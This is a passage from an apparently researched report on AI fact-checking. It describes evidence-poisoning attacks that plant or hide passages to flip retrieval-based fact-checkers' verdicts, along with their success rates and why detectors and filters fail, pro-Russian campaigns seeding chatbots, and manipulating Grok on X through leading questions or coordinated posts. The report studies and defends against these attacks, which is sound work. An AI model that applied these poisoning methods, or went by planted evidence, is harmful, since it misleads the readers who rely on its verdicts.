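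With five planted passages per claim, the attack succeeded 86% of the time when the assistant retrieved five passages and 75% of the time when it retrieved ten. The second figure is more informative because at least half of the ten passages were genuine. When the assistant retrieves only five, the planted passages can fill the whole list, leaving it no genuine evidence to use.

A single planted passage among ten reversed GPT-4o's verdict on 44% of the general-knowledge claims, which were checked against a collection of 5.4 million passages, and on 21% of the health claims. Wu and colleagues also tested an agent that wrote its own search queries, and five planted passages fooled it on 88% to 94% of claims. This seems to contradict the finding that agents resist generic poisoning. The difference may arise because this agent read only five passages per search, so the planted ones could again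 crowd out everything else, and because many of the claims were single facts that don't divide into many questions.

The attack's success depended heavily on the model's prior knowledge. It worked 52% of the time on general-knowledge claims that GPT-4o judged correctly both with and without a search, and 98% of the time on claims for which GPT-4o had answered "not enough information" both times. The attack is therefore a greater threat to checks of claims less than a day old, which professionals most want help with, and of local claims, such as those about bus fares in Harbourton, because models are unlikely to have learned much about either.

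The planted passages could be subtle. For the claim that Amsterdam is not the Dutch capital, the passage that worked described Amsterdam as the constitutional capital but The Hague as the capital in practice. A reader who knows that the Dutch government sits in The Hague could easily find this persuasive, and the passage would not obviously conflict with the genuine evidence beside it.

Some failures were visible, though. In a test of the claim that the sea level around Tuvalu isn't rising, a planted passage cited a leaked ministry report. One model accepted the report, while two others mentioned it but followed the genuine evidence. In another case, a model gave the verdict the attacker wanted but rejected the planted passage in its explanation. A reviewer who read closely might catch the contradiction, as in the experiments on users.

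Wu and colleagues state several limits. They planted only text, but real assistants can also consider who published a page and when. They did not coordinate false passages across several claims, as a campaign might. For specialised claims, web searches sometimes found too little genuine evidence to practise against, and text written by a language model was a weaker substitute on the science and health collections.

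### Spreading the evidence over more sources

Liu and colleagues found published defences for only 13 of the 53 attacks, including two of the 13 evidence attacks. A year later, Wei and colleagues still found no defences in misinformation research that directly addressed poisoning with a single document or attacks that crowd out good evidence.

Consulting several sources, as journalists have long done, can work well against attacks that hide evidence. In Abdelnabi and Fritz's tests, accuracy on supported claims stayed at 88% instead of falling to 40% when the original sentence survived somewhere else. It is difficult to hide a fare from an assistant that reads both the transit agency's fare table and a newspaper's report of it, because the attacker would have to alter both.

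It is much less effective against planting, since an attacker can create as many sources as they like. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten search agents on shopping advice, using invented brands. They kept the false claim and the number of planted pages constant but varied how well supported the pages looked. The first pages only asserted that a product was good, later ones placed the assertion in a natural-looking guide or review, and the last set added ratings, certificates and user feedback. As the false support grew, the agents became worse at recognising that the evidence was suspect.

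Agents that searched for themselves were less likely to recommend the fake brand than those given all the pages at once, but they were no better at recognising the bad evidence. Telling agents to be cautious made them check more, but those that had already accepted a false claim seldom dropped it after checking. Although these agents were giving product advice rather than checking facts, the difficulty would be the same in Harbourton. If the same person wrote five pages reporting a $4.00 fare, those pages are one source, and neither an assistant nor a reviewer can tell that from the number of links.

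### Comparing evidence that disagrees

Another option is to have the assistant compare the evidence for and against a claim. The simplest way is to judge each passage separately and take a vote. When Wu and colleagues tried voting with GPT-4o, the attack's average success rate across the four collections rose from about 68% to about 89%.

Genuine evidence often settles a claim only when several pieces are combined. One genuine page might give Harbourton's card fare in 2020 and another might give today's. Neither page can refute the claim alone, so each gets the verdict "not enough evidence". The planted page states that fares have doubled, so it counts as a vote for "supported". Two defences reduced the attack's success but did not prevent it. One grouped similar passages before voting. The other added a passage from the model's own knowledge and followed the most confident group.

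Abdelnabi and Fritz suggest comparing the pieces of planted evidence with one another. The three false sentences about *Soul Food* agreed on the studio but gave release dates in 2004, 2009 and 2012. An assistant that compared such details could warn the reviewer that its sources conflicted. Abdelnabi and Fritz did not test this, and a careful attacker could make the details consistent. Fact2Fiction already plans its false answers so that they don't contradict one another.

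### Detecting planted text

Detectors that look for odd writing have done poorly, because language models write fluently. Wu and colleagues ran a fake-news classifier on 2,000 planted passages, and it flagged 53. The best of a set of tools that look for unusual text told planted passages from genuine ones 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026), which concerns general question answering, reports that detectors set to a nominal 1% false-alarm rate caught none of 18 successful poisonings. It also reports that most successful attacks needed only one of the planted passages, so removing nearly all of them may not be enough.

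Filtering out retrieved documents that are suspiciously alike works somewhat better than rewording the claim before checking it. With 1% of documents planted, He et al. found that the filter cut Fact2Fiction's success rate against InFact from 46.0% to 26.6%, while rewording cut it only to 39.4%. They call current defences ineffective, which seems a little harsh given that the filter stopped over 40% of the successful attacks. But even with the filter, InFact gave a wrong verdict of some kind on 47.5% of the claims, down from 65.3%. Many of these errors were verdicts such as "not enough evidence", which may suit an attacker who only wants to avoid a refutation.

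*Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) proposed a defence called GLAD. It retrieves 20 sentences, scores each on how well its meaning and vocabulary fit with the rest, and discards the ten that fit worst. GLAD removed 70% to 86% of the planted sentences. One earlier defence removed 54% to 72%. Another removed 27% to 38%, although it had caught 94% in its designers' tests, which used cruder attacks.

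GLAD always discards half of the sentences, and discarding ten at random would remove about 50% of the planted ones. Removing 70% to 86% is therefore a real improvement, but a smaller one than it first appears. On the harder of two test collections, poisoning cut the program's F1 score from about 0.27 to 0.14, and GLAD raised it back to 0.24. GLAD made almost no difference to accuracy when there was no attack, so an operator could leave it on all the time.

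Qazi and colleagues planted false sentences only in the program's training data, and the evidence it retrieved during testing was clean. Their results therefore apply to attackers who corrupt an assistant's training, and not directly to those who publish a false page about a current claim. They also used only one model to write the false sentences and a small classifier to give the verdicts. Their attacker did not know about GLAD, and they say that testing an attacker who does is the most urgent next step.

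Such an attacker might need little effort, because GLAD assumes that most of the retrieved evidence is genuine and that planted sentences stand out. In He and colleagues' tests, about 65% of what DEFAME retrieved was planted at the 1% level, and 95% was planted at the 8% level. The genuine documents would then stand out instead. A filter that flags similarity as suspicious would do better in that case, but worse when the attacker plants one unusual page. An assistant could use both filters, but each also risks discarding good evidence. For example, GLAD might discard Harbourton's fare table first because it is a grid of numbers among news stories.

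All these defences examine the text, but a reviewer can also check who runs the website, when the page appeared and whether anyone else has independently reported the same thing. An assistant could help by showing the publisher and date beside each document and listing the documents a filter had removed. The reviewer might then notice that the filter had removed the transit agency's own table.

### How much test collections resemble the web

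Most of these experiments used a fixed collection of documents, which lets researchers compare systems fairly on the same evidence without publishing falsehoods that could mislead real people. But using a fixed collection also changes how difficult the attack is.

FEVER is the least realistic dataset. People wrote its claims from Wikipedia pages, often by altering a true sentence, and each claim tends to depend on very few sentences of evidence. Removing or contradicting one of those evidence sentences is therefore unusually damaging. A claim that many newspapers have covered should be harder to attack. AVeriTeC is closer to real fact-checking because its claims come from professional fact-checks and its documents from nearly 400,000 web sources.

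In both cases, the researchers put the planted text straight into the collection. On the web, an attacker also has to get a search engine to list a new page and rank it highly, and a moderator may delete it. Laboratory tests skip those steps, so their success rates probably overstate how often a given false page would work, especially on a subject with plenty of established coverage. A new page faces less competition when hardly anyone has written about the subject, as with Harbourton's fares.

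An attacker doesn't need a website, because they could add a comment to a page that assistants already read. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) examined the pages that three AI research systems retrieved and found that between 17% and 23% were user-generated, meaning that members of the public can contribute to them. The fixed collections used in laboratory tests also don't change, whereas a real attacker can check the assistant's new answers every day and publish more effective material in response. People have already planted false sources online for chatbots to find.

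Newer test collections fill some of the gaps. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mixes genuine web evidence with planted evidence in set proportions, for claims about politics, entertainment, science, health, history and everyday life. The claim and its correct verdict stay the same as the proportion of planted evidence rises, so testers can see how quickly each assistant gets worse. Every genuine document comes with its source, web address and publication date, which the ADMIT tests left out. The testers still supply the evidence, so *GPE* can't show whether a better search would have avoided the planted pages.

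Bi and colleagues' agents ran their own searches in a closed collection of about 72,000 real web pages and 770 planted ones. They saw titles, addresses and dates, and could choose which pages to open. A newsroom could build a similar test for its own assistant by saving the pages the assistant retrieves for a week's claims, adding planted pages to the private copy and running the checks again. This wouldn't test whether planted pages could rank well in a real search engine, but it would cover the newsroom's own subjects, including local ones that may have only one good source.

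## Influence campaigns aimed at fact-checkers and chatbots

Two pro-Russian operations have spread false material to fact-checkers and chatbots. Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, asks fact-checkers to verify fakes that its operators made. The Pravda network republishes Russian propaganda on about 150 websites. Few people visit these sites, but chatbots sometimes cite them.

### Requests to check a fake

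*Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024), a report by the Finnish company CheckFirst and its partner Reset Tech, gives the fullest account of the campaign of the same name. A fake would appear first on Russian-language Telegram channels and then on Kremlin-aligned websites. On X, one account posted it and another replied to newsrooms and fact-checkers with a link to the post. Finally, someone posing as a concerned citizen emailed them the links and asked whether the story was true.

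Twenty organisations gave the investigators 221 of these emails, the oldest from August 2023. The emails arrived from Monday to Friday and stopped for Western bank holidays, perhaps because the senders wanted to reach newsrooms when staff were at work. On X, the operation approached more than 800 organisations in over 75 countries, and one account posted 128 replies within a few hours.

The operators often told one story in several formats. One post on X combined a doctored photograph of graffiti with a fake screenshot of an article about it in the newspaper *Le Parisien*. A fact-checker might think the screenshot confirmed the photograph, although the same people had made both.

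Designers seem to have made most of the early fakes by hand. Forensic tests found signs of forgery in 42 of 53 graffiti photographs, and the specialist who ran them thought someone had drawn the designs in ordinary graphics software. The lettering and perspective were too consistent for the AI tools of the time. The videos mostly reused old YouTube footage under the stolen logos of real news outlets.

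AI then made the fakes faster to produce. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, a later report under the same name, counts over 700 emails and nearly 600 fakes since September 2024. Many of the fakes were AI-generated or deceptively edited, and together they impersonated more than 180 people and institutions. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*, which covers this and several other campaigns, concludes that AI has increased their speed and scale but that quality remains low. Low quality may be good enough when the targets are fact-checkers, who have to open a fake before they can judge it.

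### An attack on attention

Most of the attacks described so far aim to produce a wrong verdict or destroy trust in a correct one. Operation Overload can do damage even if every verdict is correct and everyone believes it, because refuting fakes leaves fact-checkers less time for other claims. In Harbourton, the mayor's rival could send the local newsroom ten forged bus timetables during the week it should be checking the fares.

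Sending the same email to another newsroom takes the operators almost no effort, but each newsroom has to investigate it separately unless newsrooms share their results. In *Operation “Overload”*, Debunk.org, one of the targets, mentions receiving 120 emails. At 20 minutes each, checking them would have taken one person a full working week. For about 50 of the fakes, Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and news outlets, or roughly five per fake. They note that fact-checkers often duplicated one another's work.

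An agent like Caulfield's would make refuting fakes much less work, but a person would still have to review the results. The campaign could also cause triage tools that rank claims by reach to rank its fakes too high, since the operators repost each fake in many places to make it look popular.

The operators apparently also want publicity. In February 2024, a journalist at the German outlet CORRECTIV replied to one of the emails with an assessment of the stories. The sender said they trusted it and asked whether CORRECTIV's work could "be seen by as many people as possible". Atanasova and colleagues take this as proof that the operators wanted coverage even if it called the stories false. Their interpretation is plausible because the request came from an account in a coordinated campaign, although a sincere reader might ask the same thing.

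A debunk can help the operators because it has to describe the fake, which introduces it to people who would never have seen it. Repeating a false statement can also make it seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Atanasova and colleagues tracked posts about one fake and found that they peaked when the debunks appeared and then stopped, apart from a few reposts weeks later. This fits the idea that the operators were waiting for a debunk, although the peak could also have prompted fact-checkers to publish.

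Investigators disagree somewhat about what newsrooms should do. CheckFirst asks journalists who cover a fake to explain the campaign behind it. In *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies extremism and disinformation, recommends reporting on the operation only if it gains notable engagement from real users, changes tactics, or yields large datasets that could help people detect its content.

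Publishing no check is also risky, because an assistant that searches for the claim may then find only the fake. A newsroom could perhaps post a short fact-check that search tools can find, without promoting it to readers.

### How far the fakes travelled

Most of the fakes reached few people. ISD analyzed 135 posts and found that 134 attracted little attention beyond a network of bots, according to *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025). The exception was a fake E! News video claiming that USAID, the American foreign aid agency, had paid Hollywood stars to visit Ukraine. Elon Musk reposted it, and it passed 4 million views. Community Notes contributors pointed out that E! News and one of the actors had called it bogus. Views don't show how many people believed the video, but one success on that scale may make the campaign worthwhile for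 its operators despite all the failures.

Social media companies later removed far more of the material. According to ISD, X took down 73% of sampled posts in the second quarter of 2025, up from 20% in the first, while TikTok and Bluesky took down over 90%. ISD saw no notable engagement from real users with the remaining posts and concluded that the operation was achieving little. But engagement on social media is a poor measure of a campaign that also emails fact-checkers to waste their time.

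SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* reports that staff at Faktograf in Croatia took the first few emails for genuine inquiries. A fact-checker in Montenegro regretted "every wasted minute", though the emails did not disrupt the newsroom's work overall. After fact-checkers in the region compared messages and warned one another, they learned to recognise and ignore the emails. Nobody seems to have counted the hours lost before then, or the claims that went unchecked.

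A reviewer with only one of these emails has little to judge it by except a polite request, a Gmail address and some links. The pattern becomes obvious when several newsrooms find they have received the same text. Many of the fakes were easier to expose; for example, a reverse image search traced the photo of a supposed Ukrainian refugee to a Russian dating site. But a newsroom that gets used to ignoring such emails may also ignore a real tip, because members of the public also use Gmail and write "please check".

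The operation's messages match the Kremlin's aims, but Oremus and Jiménez describe Russian state backing as presumed, not confirmed.

### Millions of articles with few readers

The Pravda network copies all its material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and republishes it in dozens of languages on sites aimed at particular countries or themes, such as NATO. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, says TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers the network.

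NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. Yet one of the network's English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network was probably designed to influence AI models, a tactic it called LLM (large language model) grooming.

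NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, said it had confirmed that the network was deliberately infiltrating chatbots. Its evidence includes the network's many articles, small audience and efforts to rank highly in search results. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a meeting there that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The network has spread Dougan's fabrications, but his speech doesn't show what the network's operators intended.

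The publishing is documented, but its purpose is inferred, and other purposes are possible. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, observe that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Millions of articles might impress a sponsor even if no person or machine ever used them.

### Two audits of chatbots

NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone deliberately seeking misinformation would.

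Alyukov and colleagues, writing in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, all of which NewsGuard had tested in some version. Of their 13 prompts, five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned false claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and five concerned obscure details found only in Pravda stories. They entered each prompt four times per chatbot in both Manchester and Bern.

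| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts per chatbot | 45, on 15 claims | 13, each entered eight times |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The two audits report fairly similar rates of chatbots linking to Pravda sites, but differ mainly on how often chatbots repeated the false claims.

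Scoring explains part of the difference. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. About ten other answers in their study cited Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and NewsGuard might have counted those too. Including them would raise the 5% to only about 7%, so scoring can't explain most of the gap unless many answers without Pravda links were also hedged.

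The wording of the prompts probably matters more. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either took the false claim for granted or sought misinformation. For example, it asked, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Ukraine's president had not banned Donald Trump's social network, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether Zelensky had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no links to Pravda sites in the answers. Someone checking the claim would probably ask "did", while someone who already believed it might ask "why", so the two rates may apply to different users.

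But neutral wording did not always help. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of the ten chatbots repeated this false claim as fact.

The chatbots may also have had more reliable sources to draw on by the second audit. NewsGuard published its findings in March 2025, and Alyukov and colleagues ran their test on 22 April, when chatbots could have found NewsGuard's report and the coverage of it.

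Both samples are effectively smaller than their answer counts. The 416 answers came from 52 pairings of a prompt with a chatbot, and three of the four chatbots answered almost the same way each time. NewsGuard's 450 answers concerned 15 claims. Testing a few different claims could have changed either result considerably.

### Deliberate seeding or gaps in coverage

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little. Of the 34 answers that linked to Pravda, 14 were responses to NewsGuard's prompts and 20 to the prompts about obscure details. The prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that if grooming had worked, the links should have appeared across all kinds of prompt.

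This is good evidence that chatbots draw on Pravda mainly when they can find little else. It also fits the laboratory finding that poisoning works best on claims about which a model has the least information. It is weaker evidence of what the operators wanted. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche stories, whereas Pravda republishes almost everything. But republishing so much will also fill many voids, without the operators having to look for them.

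Seeding and data voids can therefore both be part of the explanation. Lawfare likewise attributes some chatbot failures to accidental exposure and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

Neither audit shows that Pravda articles changed what the models learned in training. A link in a chatbot's answer suggests that the chatbot found the page in a search, which is closer to evidence poisoning than to training-data poisoning. NewsGuard wrote that 3.6 million articles were "now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, but the chatbots in its audit cited 92 articles.

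Many of the false answers can't be traced to Pravda. About 151 of NewsGuard's 450 answers repeated a false claim, and only 56 of the 450 linked to a Pravda article, so at least 95 false answers had no such link. Some of these came from two chatbots that never cite sources. Others may have drawn on the state media and influencers that Pravda copies. NewsGuard points out that blocking the network's sites would leave those original sources available.

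People can also cite the material in more trusted sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites cited in Wikipedia articles and Community Notes. An assistant that relied on one of those Wikipedia articles would link to Wikipedia, and the reader would have to check the article's references to discover Pravda.

### Later tests

Later studies tested other claims and sources, so they can't show whether the problem is growing. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an ISD study, examined how chatbots use Russian state media. According to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*, the study tested four chatbots with 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine, and nearly one in five answers cited Russian state-controlled outlets. Some of those citations may be harmless, since an answer about Russia's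 position can reasonably link to a Russian source.

In November 2025, UTS (2025) published an informal retest of two NewsGuard prompts, about Truth Social and the Trump effigy. ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. Two prompts are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result is what one would expect after fact-checkers had published the coverage that was previously missing.

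*AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes a larger test in July 2026 by Demos, a British think-tank. Demos gave models from five companies 50 claims in English, French and German. The claims came from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force. The EU and the US have sanctioned the group. The models rejected or debunked the claims in 52% of answers. In 16.6%, they endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated the group's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate.

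Another 30.9% of answers discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to developers, and the Google model it tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also old by now. Current chatbots may be better at rejecting lurid claims, such as the claim that Ukraine puts dead soldiers into meat products. Recognising a front organisation is a different problem, because its website is designed to look like a real charity's.

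The list of sources is a reader's main clue in such cases, and it can mislead even when the answer is right. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit correctly said there was no definitive evidence that Trump had ordered the closure of an American military facility in Greece, but listed three Pravda articles claiming he had. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 answers that linked to Pravda without supporting the false claim. Only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

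None of these audits measured how the answers affected readers. But Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that links reassure people who don't open them. If so, a Pravda link might make a false answer more convincing to those people.

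## Grok as a public fact-checker on X

Unlike most chatbots, which answer one person in private, Grok also answers publicly on X. Its maker, xAI, added this feature in March 2025. A user who doubts a post can reply with "@grok is this true?", and Grok posts a verdict that everyone reading the thread can see. No editor or volunteer approves the verdict before it appears, so readers have to judge it for themselves.

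Grok answers quickly. In a sample from January and February 2026, Wack and Warren found a median delay of 59 seconds between the question and the answer.

### What people ask and who sees the answers

In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied English-language fact-check requests to Grok and to a similar bot run by the AI search company Perplexity. Wack and Warren report that the latest version of the study counted 1,555,275 requests between February and September 2025. An earlier version put such requests at 7.6% of everything people asked the two bots. Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* reports that the question in its title was the most common message to Grok in the bot's first six months on X.

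*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges in many languages from Grok's first three months. The researchers used an AI model to sort the questions by purpose. About 37% were requests for general information and 18% were requests to verify something, while others were requests for a debate, a joke or a picture. The 18% is well above Renault and colleagues' 7.6%, probably because the two teams defined a fact-checking request differently and covered different languages.

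The median Grok reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 views and no likes or reposts, so a wrong verdict usually misleads a handful of people at most. But the median doesn't capture the audience for replies under the most popular posts, or for screenshots that people share afterwards. Bobek and colleagues also report that 77% of users asked Grok only once. That figure is probably too high, because they sampled replies at random, and someone who asked ten questions might appear in the sample only once.

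Grok's speed matters most when nobody else has checked the post. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, only 3.3% had a public Community Note when the researchers collected the data. Grok gave about 30 answers for every post with a note. When a note did appear, it typically came more than seven hours after someone first asked Grok. A note appears directly under the post, but Grok's answer may be buried among hundreds of replies, so it mostly benefits the person who asked.

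People may also contribute less to Community Notes because of Grok. Indicator describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected what would have happened to Community Notes without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Bobek and colleagues see the two systems as complementary, since posts that drew more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to get a helpful note. Both could be right if Grok makes people less interested in volunteering but doesn't affect which posts the remaining volunteers choose.

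### Why agreement is not accuracy

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate some of the posts. Wack and Warren report that, in the latest version of the paper, the model Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time on 188 posts, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%).

That doesn't mean Grok-3 was right 57.9% of the time, or that it was as good as a fact-checker. Suppose three fact-checkers mark 100 posts true or false. They are unanimous on 40 posts and split two to one on the other 60, so on average any two of them agree 60% of the time. Now consider two chatbots:

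| | Posts with a unanimous verdict (40) | Posts with a split verdict (60) | Average agreement with a fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | Matches 38 | Sides with the lone dissenter every time | 58% |
| Chatbot B | Matches 18 | Sides with the majority every time | 58% |

Chatbot B contradicts all three fact-checkers on 22 posts, which are probably among the easiest to settle, while Chatbot A does so on two. An honest user would much rather have A, but the average doesn't show this difference. It would help to report the posts on which the fact-checkers were unanimous separately, as Arya and colleagues did for RealTiCheck. All three fact-checkers can still be wrong about a story that broke an hour ago.

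The earlier version of the study, by Renault and colleagues, was less favourable to Grok. In its sample of 100 posts, the Grok bot agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's developer interface did better than the bot on X. xAI's models may therefore give worse answers on X, where most people ask for fact-checks. With samples this small, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

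Two chatbots don't provide an independent check on each other. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6% of the posts they both rated, and for 13.6% of those posts, one bot said true and the other said false. When they agree, both may have relied on the same bad report.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a verdict came from Grok, which didn't happen with Perplexity. Some readers may therefore be unpersuaded by a correct verdict just because it came from Grok.

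### Confirming true posts

About half of the posts people ask Grok to check may be accurate. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 questions to Grok, a 10% sample of those containing phrases such as "is this true". They left out replies and deleted posts. Grok judged 51.4% of the posts true, counting only those that got a clear verdict. With mixed answers and refusals included, the figures are 40% true, 38% false, 20% mixed and 2% declined.

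These are Grok's verdicts, so they don't establish how many posts were true. The researchers gave a sample to a Perplexity model, which agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts it couldn't settle. The collected posts may also lean towards true ones, because the search phrases would miss questions like "is this fake?" or "is this AI?", which someone suspicious of a picture might ask. About one post in nine had disappeared by the time the researchers collected the text, and people may be quicker to delete false posts than true ones.

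Even if the real share is somewhat lower, Grok often confirms that claims are true, which other fact-checkers mostly don't do. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of about 118,000 professional fact-checks, from 39 organisations, found a claim true. The share is low largely because newsrooms choose to check claims that seem false and harmful. By contrast, Wisconsin Watch, which answers questions assigned by readers, reached a "true" verdict in almost three-quarters of its checks.

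Community Notes volunteers can write notes saying that a post is accurate, but X doesn't display those notes to the public. Volunteers wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in the sample. Raters marked these notes helpful in 61% of ratings, compared with 50% for notes calling a post misleading.

Confirming that a true claim is true can be very useful. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, human fact-checks helped almost entirely by making people more willing to believe true headlines. A Harbourton resident who has read several false posts about fares might doubt an accurate one, and a quick reply confirming that the card fare is $2.80 would resolve that doubt.

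On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli attack on Iran, a missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 160 children and five staff members. Posts on X claimed that real footage of the school came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), the organisation's Persian-language fact-checking service, Factnameh, traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited this work to people who asked. Between the start of the war and the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok mentioned Factnameh 560 times, in 17 languages. Few fact-checking services could have answered so many people in so many languages themselves.

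ASL19 counted mentions rather than correct answers, and it acknowledges that Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material. The example also shows that Grok depended on fact-checking that people had done. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked the programs that AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. Grok may be unable to use the findings of organisations that block these programs.

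A "true" verdict can also leave out context. Volunteers' notes warning that a post was misleading appeared under 1.6% of the posts that Grok had judged true. In over a third of these cases, the volunteers objected to something other than the central claim, such as the framing or outdated information.

### Verdicts without sources

Most of Grok's answers give readers no source to check. Wack and Warren found that 30.4% named a source or included a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to "reports" or "searches", and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence.

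If Grok writes that "reports confirm the fare has doubled", a reader can't tell whether the reports are the transit agency's fare table, a newspaper article or five posts by the mayor's rival. To find out, they have to redo the fact-check themselves.

If Grok gives a wrong verdict without citing sources, users can't tell whether it misread a good source or relied on a planted one. They can ask for its sources in a follow-up, but Grok may then look for pages that support what it has already written.

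Grok's answers are public, so one reader who opens a link to a source can warn everyone else in the thread, even if many of them wouldn't open it themselves. Private chatbots lack this advantage, but Grok loses most of it by leaving out its sources.

### Full Fact's tests with fakes

Over five months, Full Fact (2026) asked ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Google's Gemini about fake content and false claims circulating online. It asked before and after publishing its own article on each subject, and recorded 39 major errors.

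Many of the errors involved pictures or videos. Grok described AI-generated videos of a cost of living protest and of a small boat crossing the English Channel as real. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all accepted as real a fake picture of people forming a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Grok still called that picture real after Full Fact published its fact-check. An assistant that searches the web should in principle improve once a good fact-check exists, but it has to find the article and match it to the picture.

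The assistants also sometimes rejected real footage or true claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro dismissed real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, when only its caption was wrong. Grok wrongly denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales.

Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. It tested Grok 4 through the developer interface, and the bot on X may behave differently. The questions were about material that Full Fact had found worth debunking, so they were much harder than typical questions. In Wack and Warren's sample, only 5% of answered questions were about whether an image or video was authentic, though their search phrases probably missed some of these.

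Chatbots have done better in other tests. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. Written stories that journalists have already investigated are probably easier for a chatbot to check than a new fake video.

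Full Fact has since begun a broader test. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and on some of the more sensitive civic questions no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation. But the chatbots sometimes gave out-of-date figures, or rules that applied in only one part of the UK. In a few cases their answers changed from day to day, which someone who asked only once wouldn't see.

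### The person who words the question

Grok answers publicly on X, so someone who asks it a leading question can mislead an audience that pays more attention to the verdict than to the question. With a private chatbot, they would mainly mislead themselves.

The Quint, an Indian news site, describes a dispute over a post that used an education survey to compare the states of Uttar Pradesh and Tamil Nadu. A user asked Grok to check the post, and Grok replied that there was "no agenda, just numbers talking". The post's author then shared a screenshot of a similar answer to defend it. Perplexity also called the claim true, but its answer changed when another user rephrased the question, and a more detailed question produced an answer that the comparison might be misleading.

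People in that dispute could get a more convenient answer from Grok by choosing what to ask, without deceiving it. In Harbourton, the mayor's rival might ask, "Has the price of a ticket gone from $2.00 to $4.00 since 2020?" Grok could truthfully say yes, because the price of a paper ticket has risen by that much. The rival could then post a screenshot of the answer, without the question, under a claim that fares have doubled. A reader might catch this by finding the original thread or asking Grok again in neutral words, but the screenshot gives them little reason to do either.

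The way Grok writes may add to the problem. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking organisation, observes in *You know nothing, Grok* that Grok almost always copies the user's tone and language. This may make its answers seem to take the user's side.

### People who post on X

Bobek and colleagues note that Grok draws on live discussion on X when it replies. This helps with breaking news, when witnesses may post hours before a newspaper reports anything. It also lets an attacker feed Grok false claims without building a website. The mayor's rival could have 20 accounts complain about paying $4.00 and then ask Grok whether fares have doubled.

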